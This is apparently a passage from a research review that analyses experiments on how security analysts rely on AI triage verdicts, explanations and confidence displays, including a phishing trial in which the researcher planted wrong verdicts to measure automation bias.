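Almost all of ContextBuddy's testers were novices. Professionals might be better at resisting bad advice, but testing this requires giving them some. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment with 167 professional security analysts. Some of them saw verdicts from a Microsoft AI agent, including two per person that Bono had deliberately made wrong.

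The analysts judged emails, not network alerts as in ContextBuddy's task, and the agent gave verdicts instead of suggesting context. A verdict probably influences decisions more than a suggested category does, so the trial is good evidence of how professionals treat an AI's conclusions, but it applies to suggested context only by analogy.

### How Bono planted the errors

Attackers send phishing emails to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Employees report suspicious emails to the SOC, where analysts separate real attacks from newsletters and other harmless mail. Microsoft's agent uses a large language model to classify each report and write a short explanation.

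Bono started with 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch or miss. For a planted miss, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious", and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine one. Bono also made sure that nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the email. There were ten planted misses and five planted false alarms, which were harmless emails with a "malicious" verdict.

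Each analyst judged 25 emails:

| | Agent's verdict: malicious | Agent's verdict: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | 4 | 1 (planted) |
| Harmless email | 1 (planted) | 19 |

The agent's precision and recall on this queue are both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 controls saw their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 informed analysts saw the five flagged emails first, with the agent's verdict on screen and its explanation in a file. Bono told them that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The 59 analysts in the blind group saw the emails in the same order as the informed group but didn't know that an AI had produced that order.

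Every analyst could open a folder with screenshots of the email, its text, its links and what those links led to. They answered once per email and could not go back. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one on a harmless email. Analysts who worked in good faith received between $35 and $85, depending on how they ranked for speed and accuracy.

The 167 exclude 13 participants whom Bono removed for scoring below 40%: three informed, six blind and four controls. Removing people because of their results can bias a randomised trial, since the AI may affect who scores badly. The numbers are similar across groups, and Bono reports that the exclusions did not change the qualitative results. However, if the score was the share of correct answers, anyone below 40% must have called at least 11 of the 20 harmless emails malicious. The trial may therefore understate how many false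 alarms analysts raise.

### The gains depend on hiding the cleared emails

According to the abstract, the agent improved accuracy, measured by F1, by 77% and let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Both figures are estimates for a workflow that nobody in the trial used. The product, according to Microsoft's documentation, closes reports it judges harmless and leaves only those it judges malicious open for an analyst. In the trial, the informed analysts judged all 25 emails. To estimate how the product would perform, Bono kept their answers on the emails the agent flagged and replaced their answers on the emails it cleared with the agent's verdicts.

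| | Controls | Informed, if the agent is always right | Informed, if its precision and recall are 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 | | 77% | 48% |

The perfect precision in the middle column follows from the assumptions. If the agent never flags a harmless email and analysts see only flagged emails, they can't raise a false alarm. Their only possible error is to reject a correct verdict, which they did 12% of the time. An analyst who confirmed every flagged email without reading it would have an F1 of 1.00.

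The analysts did not improve on the agent's F1 in the more realistic scenario either. The agent alone had a precision and recall of 0.80, for an F1 of 0.80. The informed analysts rejected some of its false alarms, which raised precision to 0.88, but they also rejected some real attacks, which lowered recall to 0.70. The resulting F1 was 0.77.

The comparison understates the agent's relative gain in one respect. The controls' precision of 0.42 seems to come from their 25-email queues, in which 20% of the emails were malicious, compared with only about 12% of the original 93. At the lower rate, the controls would have had more harmless emails to mistake for attacks, and therefore a lower F1.

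The gain in speed also comes mainly from hiding emails. When 12% of reports are malicious, an analyst has to read about 8.5 reports to reach one attack. If a perfect agent removes the harmless ones, the analyst can reach up to 8.5 times as many attacks in the same time without reading any better. The reported factor is lower, at 6.5, partly because informed analysts spent longer on malicious emails. Bono did the same calculation for the blind group and attributed 83% of the gain to hiding the cleared emails and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The factor falls to 5.0 if the agent's precision and recall are 80%, and to 3.1 if, in addition, one report in five is malicious. Since Microsoft's internal measurements are close to 80%, a SOC would do better to plan with the 48% and 5.0 than with the figures in the abstract.

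The trial was too small to support Bono's conclusion that these gains come without a loss of protection. Bono bases this on recall with the 80% agent, which did not differ significantly from the controls' (p = 0.497). But the estimated change is a fall of four percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-value runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8. One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work, and the trial cannot establish that it would.

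The raw averages differ by nine points. The smaller estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for experience. Recall was 8 to 9 points higher among analysts with less than a year in the job than among others, and the informed group had fewer of these newer analysts (20%, against 31% of controls). But that imbalance accounts for only about one point, so it is unclear why the adjustment is so large.

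### How the verdicts changed analysts' decisions

The informed analysts' answers on the full queue show how analysts respond when they also read the cleared emails. The table gives the share of analysts' answers that matched the agent's verdict. The controls never saw the verdicts, so their share shows how often analysts would have given the same answer without them.

| Agent's verdict | Informed | Controls | Difference in points | p |
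|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% | 6 | 0.568 |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 | 0.009 |
| Not malicious, wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% | 29 | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of informed analysts (26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% of controls (9 of 52). Each analyst had one such planted miss. Controls missed the other malicious emails at almost the same rate (18%), so the planted ones were not unusually hard. The informed analysts had the same screenshots and links to check as controls, so this looks like automation bias in professional analysts.

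Like the ContextBuddy user study, the trial can't count reversals, because each analyst answered only once, but it can give a minimum. If the controls are a fair guide to what the informed analysts would have done alone, 83% of the informed analysts would have recognised the planted miss, and at least a third of those (29 of the 83 percentage points) got it wrong because of how Bono presented it.

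Informed analysts differed from controls in the order of their emails as well as in seeing the verdicts. They always met the planted miss after the five flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones, while controls could meet it anywhere. A long run of harmless emails might make anyone less watchful. The blind group had the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper's table of behaviour omits that group.

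The agent's "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts were not accepting them without checking, and adds that informed analysts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than controls did. Neither point is conclusive. With about 50 people in each group, a six-point difference on planted false alarms is compatible with a true increase of 25 points. The order of the emails could also explain the extra time, because four of the five malicious emails were among the first five that informed analysts saw, when they were still learning the task.

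The timing table has unclear units. It lists the informed group's times as 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 seconds per harmless email and 50.5 seconds per email for the "full corpus". An overall average can't be larger than the averages for both types of email, and nobody can open a folder of screenshots and judge an email in two seconds. The figures make sense if the first two are minutes per email and the third is minutes for the whole queue, since 5 malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each would take 50 minutes. The controls' figures also fit this reading.

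Analysts had some reason to rely more on "not malicious" verdicts, because Bono had told them that these were right 95% of the time. Under the trial's scoring, calling an email malicious raises the expected score only if the probability of an attack is above 20%. After the agent clears an email, that probability is 5%, so an analyst should accept the verdict unless the email looks fairly suspicious. On the 20 cleared emails, informed analysts averaged about 18.5 points out of a possible 23 and controls averaged 15.7, while accepting every verdict without reading the emails would have scored 19.

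### What a missed attack would have to cost

Whether the verdicts helped on cleared emails depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Suppose the agent clears 100 emails, of which five are malicious, the same proportion as in the trial. The rates in the table of behaviour then give these results:

| Who reads the 100 cleared emails | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
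| Analysts who don't see the verdicts | 33 | 0.9 |
| Analysts who see the verdicts | 13 | 2.3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 5 |

Showing analysts the verdicts prevents about 20 false alarms (21% of 95) and adds about 1.5 misses (29% of 5), or about 14 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The verdicts therefore help overall only if a miss does less harm than about 14 false alarms.

The trial's scoring treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so by that standard the verdicts helped. A real SOC could reasonably use a much higher ratio. A false alarm may waste a few minutes and delay a legitimate email, while a missed phishing email can give an attacker an employee's password. But many missed emails do no damage, because nobody enters a password or another defence stops the attack. Each organisation would have to estimate the ratio for itself.

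The figure of 14 is also imprecise. Working back from the p-values, the 21-point difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 points, and the 29-point difference from about 12 to 46. The break-even point also rises quickly when attacks are rarer among the cleared emails. If q is the share of cleared emails that are malicious, then

break-even cost of a miss = 0.21 × (1 − q) / (0.29 × q)

If an agent had a precision and recall of 80% and 12% of the reports were malicious, about 2.7% of the emails it cleared would be attacks. The break-even point would be about 26 false alarms, or 72 if only 1% of the cleared emails were attacks. This assumes that analysts agree with the agent as often as they did in the trial. They might well agree more often if attacks were rarer, which would add misses and lower the break-even point.

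### Should analysts skip the cleared emails?

Bono argues that having analysts read emails with a "not malicious" verdict takes a lot of time and adds little protection, because analysts who see that verdict mostly agree with it.

At the trial's pace, an informed analyst would need about three hours to read 100 cleared emails. Real investigations may take much longer, since Microsoft puts manual triage at up to 30 minutes per alert. But the benefit of reading them is larger than Bono suggests, because informed analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, or 2.7 of the five attacks in the example. Ignoring reading time, skipping the cleared emails is better than reading them with the verdicts only if a miss does less harm than about five false alarms.

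If the problem is that verdicts make people less careful, the same results could support a SOC hiding the verdicts instead of the emails. Analysts who read the cleared emails without seeing the verdicts would catch about four of the five attacks, but they would need about four hours and raise 33 false alarms.

The main objection to skipping cleared emails is that analysts then don't see the agent's misses. An attack that an analyst would have stopped may succeed, and the SOC loses its check on the agent's recall. Analysts can measure precision from the flagged emails, which they read anyway, but they can measure recall only by looking for attacks among the cleared ones. If attackers found a style of email that the agent tended to clear, and its recall fell from 80% to 60%, the analysts' queue would get shorter and it could look as if there were fewer attacks.

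Skipping also affects what the agent learns. Analysts can teach it by correcting a verdict and explaining why, but if they open only flagged emails, nearly all their corrections will concern false alarms. Many such corrections could make the agent more likely to clear suspicious emails. Microsoft's documentation says that the agent logs every decision and that analysts can change its classifications, so they have the information needed to find a miss, but someone has to look for it.

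A SOC could have analysts check a random sample of the cleared emails. In the trial, informed analysts caught 54% of planted misses and controls caught 83%, so the check would probably work better with the agent's verdicts hidden. At those rates, if a sample of 100 emails contained five attacks, analysts would catch about four on average with the verdicts hidden and about three with them shown.

Real misses may be harder to catch than the planted ones. Bono made the planted misses from emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and most of the control group recognised them too. An email that fools the agent may also be more convincing to people. If so, a second reader would catch fewer of the agent's misses than the trial implies, which would strengthen the case for skipping the second reading.

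Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the paper's emphasis favours the product. The abstract mentions that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts but omits the 29-point increase in missed attacks when the agent wrongly cleared an email. The full paper does report that increase, and the calculations here depend on it. Microsoft has since extended the agent to some cloud and identity alerts, as a preview, citing improvements in "controlled evaluations" of the phishing version. Bono's trial can't show how analysts would treat the agent's verdicts on those alerts, which may require quite different evidence to assess.

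### A study of 148 analysts without planted errors

For *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, tested analysts on security alerts instead of emails. In July and August 2025, it randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC and incident response experience to work either manually or with Dropzone AI, a commercial agent that investigates alerts.

Everyone investigated the same two alerts. The first concerned public access to a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud, and the second a series of failed logins to Microsoft Entra, a service that manages user accounts. Dropzone AI notes that these were tier-2 investigations. The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and the times from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*:

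| | With AI | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, storage alert | 97% | 68% |
| Accuracy, login alert | 85% | 63% |
| Time, storage alert | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Time, login alert | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |

An answer was accurate if the participant correctly identified whether the alert required further action. The alliance summarises the gain as "22–29%", but these are percentage points. Its press release also swaps the two figures, giving 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives manual accuracies of 86% and 81%, which would make the gains only 11 and 4 points. The alliance's own figures are more credible because they match its summary.

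The gains are large, but the study doesn't seem to have tested the effect of wrong advice. The alliance's descriptions of the design mention no incorrect AI verdicts, planted or accidental, and its list of the full report's results includes nothing on how analysts responded to AI errors. If Dropzone's agent reached the right conclusion on both alerts, a participant who copied it without thinking would have scored 100%, so one couldn't tell careful use from blind trust by the scores. On the login alert, 15% of the AI group answered wrongly, but without the agent's own conclusions one can't tell whether they followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

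The confidence ratings don't show whether the gains came from over-reliance on the AI. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though the manual group was wrong about a third of the time, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Virtualization Review nevertheless infers from these ratings that the gains did not come from over-reliance. To detect over-reliance, the alliance would have needed cases in which the AI was wrong.

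The alliance also reports that AI protects analysts from fatigue. It scored each investigation on seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. The study used only two alerts, and they were of different kinds, so completeness may have fallen because the second was harder or needed different steps. The length of the notes is even weaker evidence, because participants who had an AI's findings on screen could reuse the text.

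Like Bono's trial, this study had a vendor's backing. The alliance says that its own researchers did the analysis and that Dropzone AI, a corporate member that supported the project, had no influence on the content. Dropzone's website describes the study as independent on one page and as commissioned by Dropzone on another.

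## Showing confidence and explanations so that analysts can judge advice

In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the AI agent's verdicts were more likely to miss the attacks it had wrongly cleared. Hiding the verdicts would also remove their help on other cases, so researchers have looked for ways to help people tell good advice from bad. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts these remedies into two kinds. One kind informs people about the AI, through explanations or a stated confidence level. The other gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their decision before they see the advice.

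### The case for explanations

An analyst who sees only the verdict "harmless" can either accept it or investigate from scratch. When the AI also gives a reason, such as that every web request returned a 404, the analyst can check the log and reject the verdict if any reply carried content.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. The 404 explanation meets that condition, but a SHAP chart for a network flow usually doesn't, because deciding whether a packet rate should count as evidence of probing takes much the same knowledge as judging the flow.

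For an explanation to help analysts reject wrong advice, it must also look wrong, and analysts must read it. Bono's planted misses came with plausible explanations, so even a careful reader would have found little to object to. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that many participants spent little time on the explanations.

### Four ways to explain a recommendation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared styles of explanation on security alerts. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four per style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. The alerts appeared on a dashboard modelled on a SIEM, each with an AI recommendation.

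| Style | What participants saw | Accuracy | Changed their first judgement | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A probability bar | 65% | 12% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 18% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | What would change the recommendation, with sliders to try it | 78% | 19% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | A probability bar, with a rationale one click away | 82% | 23% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

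Each style accounts for 96 decisions, so the gap between 65% and 82% is about 17 decisions, or 0.7 alerts per person. The difference between the hybrid and counterfactual styles was not statistically significant.

Rajhans calls the changed judgements "decision reversals", but the definition covers any change after reading the explanation, whether for better or worse. The paper describes the hybrid's 23% reversal rate as "justified" but doesn't report how many of the changes led to a right answer.

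With the hybrid display, participants made about 22 revisions and ended with 79 right answers and 17 wrong ones. If all 22 revisions were corrections, accuracy rose from 59% to 82%. But as many as 17 could have changed right answers to wrong ones. In that case, if the other five were corrections, accuracy fell from 95% to 82%.

That second case is unlikely. With the confidence bar alone, participants ended with 62 right answers after about 12 revisions, so they started with at most 74 (77%). If first judgements were about equally accurate under every style, at most eight of the hybrid's 22 revisions were reversals. That is still a wide range, but Rajhans could count the reversals without a new experiment because the dashboard logged the changes.

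Every participant saw a recommendation and an explanation on every alert, so the study compares the four styles with each other but not with a bare recommendation or no AI. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right. If it was right on 90% of alerts, people with the hybrid display did worse than the AI alone. It is also unclear whether the alerts rotated among the styles. If each style had its own four alerts instead, the hybrid may have had easier ones.

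The paper also reports that the hybrid had the highest "trust calibration" score, at 77.9 out of 100. The score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score seems to mean more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted. Rajhans says that some less experienced participants accepted the written rationales uncritically, but the paper doesn't report how often participants followed wrong advice. Rajhans describes the resulting design guidelines as preliminary because the sample was small.

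### When explanations increase acceptance of wrong advice

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison that Rajhans left out. In the study, 320 people judged either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and three quarters also saw an explanation that the model wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

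People who saw the neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more, which may explain why accuracy did not differ significantly.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy on a task with two possible answers, then

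change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and explanations make analysts ten percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Analysts' accuracy rises by five points, although they have become no better at spotting the AI's errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved their accuracy by making them follow the advice more, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

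In a SOC, where attacks are rare, this kind of gain can be misleading. Suppose an AI has called 100 alerts harmless, but five are attacks. If explanations make analysts ten points more likely to accept the verdict whether or not it is correct, they will raise 9.5 fewer false alarms and miss 0.5 more attacks on average. Accuracy rises by nine points, but the SOC is worse off if a missed attack does more harm than 19 false alarms.

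Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that split the advice into parts. The AI made one assessment of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications, and some participants saw both as well as the combined assessment. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

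In a real system, agreement between assessments probably carries some information, so following it isn't always a mistake. But a display showing that packet counts and payload information both suggest an alert is harmless could reassure an analyst in the same way, and an attacker who disguised both would benefit. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

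### Tying confidence to the cost of a missed attack

Analysts can read a probability faster than an argument, and it can help them decide. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people made better decisions when they saw information about the AI's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction. But even an accurate probability isn't enough for an analyst to decide what to do. Even a 10% chance of an attack may justify escalating, depending on how much harm a missed attack would do.

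*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a display that accounts for this cost and tests it in a simulation on UNSW-NB15, one of the two datasets used for ContextBuddy. Its simulated decision-makers are much simpler than ContextBuddy's. Each one escalates an alert if a classifier's probability of an attack is at least a fixed cut-off.

The "baseline" decision-maker escalates at 0.5. The "misaligned" one stands for an analyst who sees raw confidence scores and acts only on high ones, so it escalates at 0.7. The "aligned" one uses calibrated probabilities and a cut-off of 0.0909, the break-even point if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. To calibrate the scores, the researchers fitted a curve that converts each raw score into an estimate of how often flows with that score are attacks. They did this for two classifiers, and counted each missed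 attack as ten units of cost and each false alarm as one:

| Classifier | Decision-maker | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
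| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The paper concludes that misaligned displays significantly increase missed attacks. Misses rose by 37% with logistic regression but by only 0.4% with the random forest, where far fewer false alarms slightly reduced the total cost.

With logistic regression, the aligned decision-maker missed 90% fewer attacks than the baseline but raised 57% more false alarms. With the random forest, it missed over 99% fewer attacks and raised 50% more false alarms. These changes are roughly what one would expect from lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.09. Calibration may have contributed little, since both calibration methods keep alerts in the same order, which makes them equivalent to choosing a different cut-off on the raw scores. The researchers could have tested this by also applying the 0.09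 cut-off to the raw scores. Another useful comparison would be a rule of escalating everything, which would miss no attacks but incur a penalty of one unit per harmless flow. The aligned logistic regression has a lower total penalty than this rule only if the data contained more than 43,256 harmless flows.

The display also labels probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55 as highly uncertain, and a safety rule requires escalating those alerts whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.09, the rule never changes a decision, because these alerts are already well above it.

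The random forest's results look odd because its higher-scoring flows were much less likely to be attacks than its lower-scoring ones. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 changed the decision on 109 attacks and 4,353 harmless flows, so only about 2% of the flows that scored in that range were attacks. Going from the baseline to the aligned setting flagged another 27,323 attacks and 5,973 harmless flows, so 82% of these lower-scoring flows were attacks. Either the forest ranked the flows very badly, or its calibrated scores came from a differently trained model. The fall from 27,400 misses to 77 is therefore doubtful.

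None of this shows how analysts would respond to the display, because the researchers assumed that people who see raw scores use 0.7 as their threshold for escalating and that people who see the aligned display always follow its recommendation. They planned a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would each judge the same alerts under all three displays, but left it for future work because of limits on resources and ethics approval. Such a study would need to include wrong recommendations, because analysts could over-rely on the aligned display's advice about whether to escalate, as they can on any other verdict.

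### Deciding before seeing the advice

The main alternative is to withhold the advice until the analyst has made a decision. This is one of several designs known as cognitive forcing, which interrupt automatic acceptance. The AI can't have influenced the analyst's first decision, so any case where the two disagree deserves a second look. The SOC would also have the analyst's decisions from before and after the advice, which it needs to count reversals.

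*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes two early experiments with promising results. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. In the other, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had decided first.

Spillner and colleagues then ran their own test and found the opposite. The 298 people who completed it judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice that was wrong in four cases. About half saw the advice immediately, and the others had to answer first. Those who answered first accepted wrong advice significantly more often (p = 0.001), with or without explanations. If the reported coefficient of 0.46 is an ordinary difference in log-odds, it would raise a 50% chance of accepting wrong advice to about 61%.

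Carelessness doesn't easily explain this result. Someone rushing would probably accept advice shown at once but keep their first answer if the advice came later, which would make deciding first look better than it is. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's view. The cases were hypothetical and nothing depended on the answers, so professionals with more knowledge and more at stake might hold to their first decisions more firmly. Participants' reported trust was only weakly correlated with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.25), which is another reason not to treat Rajhans's trust scores as evidence of behaviour.

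Other recent evidence is mixed too. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs worked least well for people with little inclination to think hard, who presumably need them most.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people benefit less from good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had more to gain from following it than resisting it. Deciding first might have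 worked better in a trial with more wrong advice.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants in earlier research tended to find the most effective of these designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who decided first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8 for the others. The delay could be much longer in a SOC, where reaching a first decision may mean doing the whole investigation. On the storage alert in the Cloud Security Alliance's study, for example, if analysts had to decide first, they would need about 105 minutes, the time the manual group took, before opening the AI's findings.

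The design is easier to apply to suggested context than to verdicts. An analyst could choose which categories to read, make a provisional decision, and only then see what the assistant would add. ContextBuddy's simulated analysts worked in this order. The suggestions could then only add to what the analyst reads, so the analyst would be less likely to overlook a category because the assistant had left it out. But people would probably lose the time that ContextBuddy saved in the user study if they had to start from the full set of categories.

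Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first decision only when the AI's confidence is low. In a SOC, this would spare analysts the extra step on most routine alerts, but they would also skip it on attacks that the AI had labelled harmless with high confidence. To catch some of those, the SOC could also ask for a first decision on a random sample of high-confidence cases.

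## How real analysts and real alerts differ from the simulation

The simulation's results apply better to a SOC the more its analysts and alerts resemble real ones. Few researchers have watched professionals closely enough to judge the resemblance. In their field study, Kersten and colleagues watched the five tier-1 analysts who carried out the 400 investigations, and later four others who had a tool that gathers relevant information.

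### What tier-1 analysts read and skipped

All nine analysts were interns from a master's programme in cybersecurity, with about three months' experience. Real attacks were too rare to wait for, so the researchers replayed the traffic of ten recorded attacks into the SOC's sensors. This produced 22 alerts that deserved escalation, which they mixed with 178 real alerts that did not. Two of the five analysts investigated each alert.

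About a year later, the four analysts with the tool carried out 36 investigations, two for each of 18 alerts from the same set. Ten of the 18 came from the replayed attacks. The table gives the share of investigations in which analysts considered each type of information, whether they looked it up or remembered it:

| Type of information | Attacks, no tool | Other alerts, no tool | Attacks, with tool | Other alerts, with tool |
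|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the customer | 80% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Related or earlier alerts | 50% | 48% | 100% | 75% |
| Behaviour of the internal machine | 98% | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence about the attack and attacker | 89% | 54% | 100% | 69% |

Without the tool, analysts considered no other alerts in half of the attack investigations. When they did, they often relied on memory. For example, one analyst remarked that attempts to guess SSH passwords happened "quite often". Only one of the five ever searched the SIEM to see how often an alert had fired before.

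Analysts with the tool made this search more often. They also needed fewer actions on attack alerts, with a median of 5.5 compared with eight for analysts without it (p = 0.031). On other alerts, the number of actions was not significantly lower (p = 0.83), and some analysts kept looking after they had enough to dismiss the alert. The two groups were different people, and the second had only four analysts, so some of the difference could be due to the individuals rather than the tool.

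Kersten and colleagues don't report how many alerts each group classified correctly, although every investigation ended in a decision and the researchers knew which alerts came from attacks. They conclude that the tool made analysts more efficient without reducing the quality of their analysis, but they base the claim about quality on the range of information the analysts collected.

The 2023 experiment by Kersten and colleagues, with ten tier-1 analysts, provides better evidence on accuracy. Following a set process that covers the four types of information in a fixed order raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%, which means the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones was multiplied by 2.67. An analyst who was right 60% of the time would go from odds of 1.5 to 4, which is 80% accuracy. One who was right 90% of the time would reach 96%.

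A checklist is the same for every alert and requires no records of past investigations. ContextBuddy would have to do better than a checklist to justify the work of recording and imitating analysts, but the simulation did not include one.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

One of the analysts with the tool dismissed an alert about stolen data after finding that the attacker had never managed to connect. "I don't really understand the attack," the analyst said. The missing connection was a good enough reason because this SOC escalated only successful attacks, but analysts can also reach the right decision for a bad reason.

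In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC, 30 minutes to judge them, and no AI. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a real security problem and explain why in their own words:

| Case | Correct answer | Right decisions (of 12) | Right decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
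| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked call to an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets from a WiFi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, quarantined | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. By the paper's main count, the analysts also gave the right reason for 22 of their correct decisions, which is 37% of all 60, or 39% of the 57 that came with an explanation. The results for the individual cases, however, add up to 23.

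Moosmann and colleagues marked the explanations strictly, rejecting answers that only repeated the alert's name or said that everything was normal, because these would not help a colleague. They acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Their answer key classifies the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but in a footnote they write that the machine should never have produced this traffic and call it a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy was 75%.

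*A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (2024), by Kersten, Darré and colleagues, describes an earlier test of the tool used in the field study. Four analysts got 36 of 40 decisions right. Moosmann and colleagues, who cite the paper for comparison, found no details on whether the analysts' explanations were correct.

An analyst can judge one alert correctly for a wrong reason, then misjudge the next by the same reasoning. One participant justified a decision by writing "action was prevented, it is OK". This reasoning gives the right answer for the WiFi device, whose traffic a firewall had blocked, but not for the blocked call to a control server, because the block does not remove the malware that made the call. An analyst who reasoned this way and saw only cases like the first could have a perfect score and still be likely to miss an infection.

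A simulated analyst's classifier may also have learned a coincidence in the data rather than what an attack does to network traffic. Both can produce the correct label with high confidence on alerts like those it was trained on, so its score on them would not reveal the problem. Testing it on traffic from another network could help distinguish the two, because a coincidence is less likely to hold there.

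The study offers some support for the idea behind ContextBuddy. Participants often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. They struggled to find it in the time they had, and a good suggestion could help with that.

### What the simulated analysts lacked

A simulated analyst reads its last alert as carefully as its first, and reading takes it almost no effort. It typically took nine actions per alert, while the interns took a median of four. Real analysts leave more unread, so suggestions could help them more than they helped the simulated analysts. But following a suggestion takes time, and most of Moosmann and colleagues' participants already felt they had too little.

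The simulated analysts' trust in suggestions also did not change with experience, so they would consider the next suggestion the same way even after ten useless ones in a row. A person might stop opening suggestions by then, or might stop questioning them after ten good ones, as the analysts in the phishing trial may have done with "not malicious" verdicts. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, five participants said they used AI but felt unsafe doing so, and the other seven did not use it.

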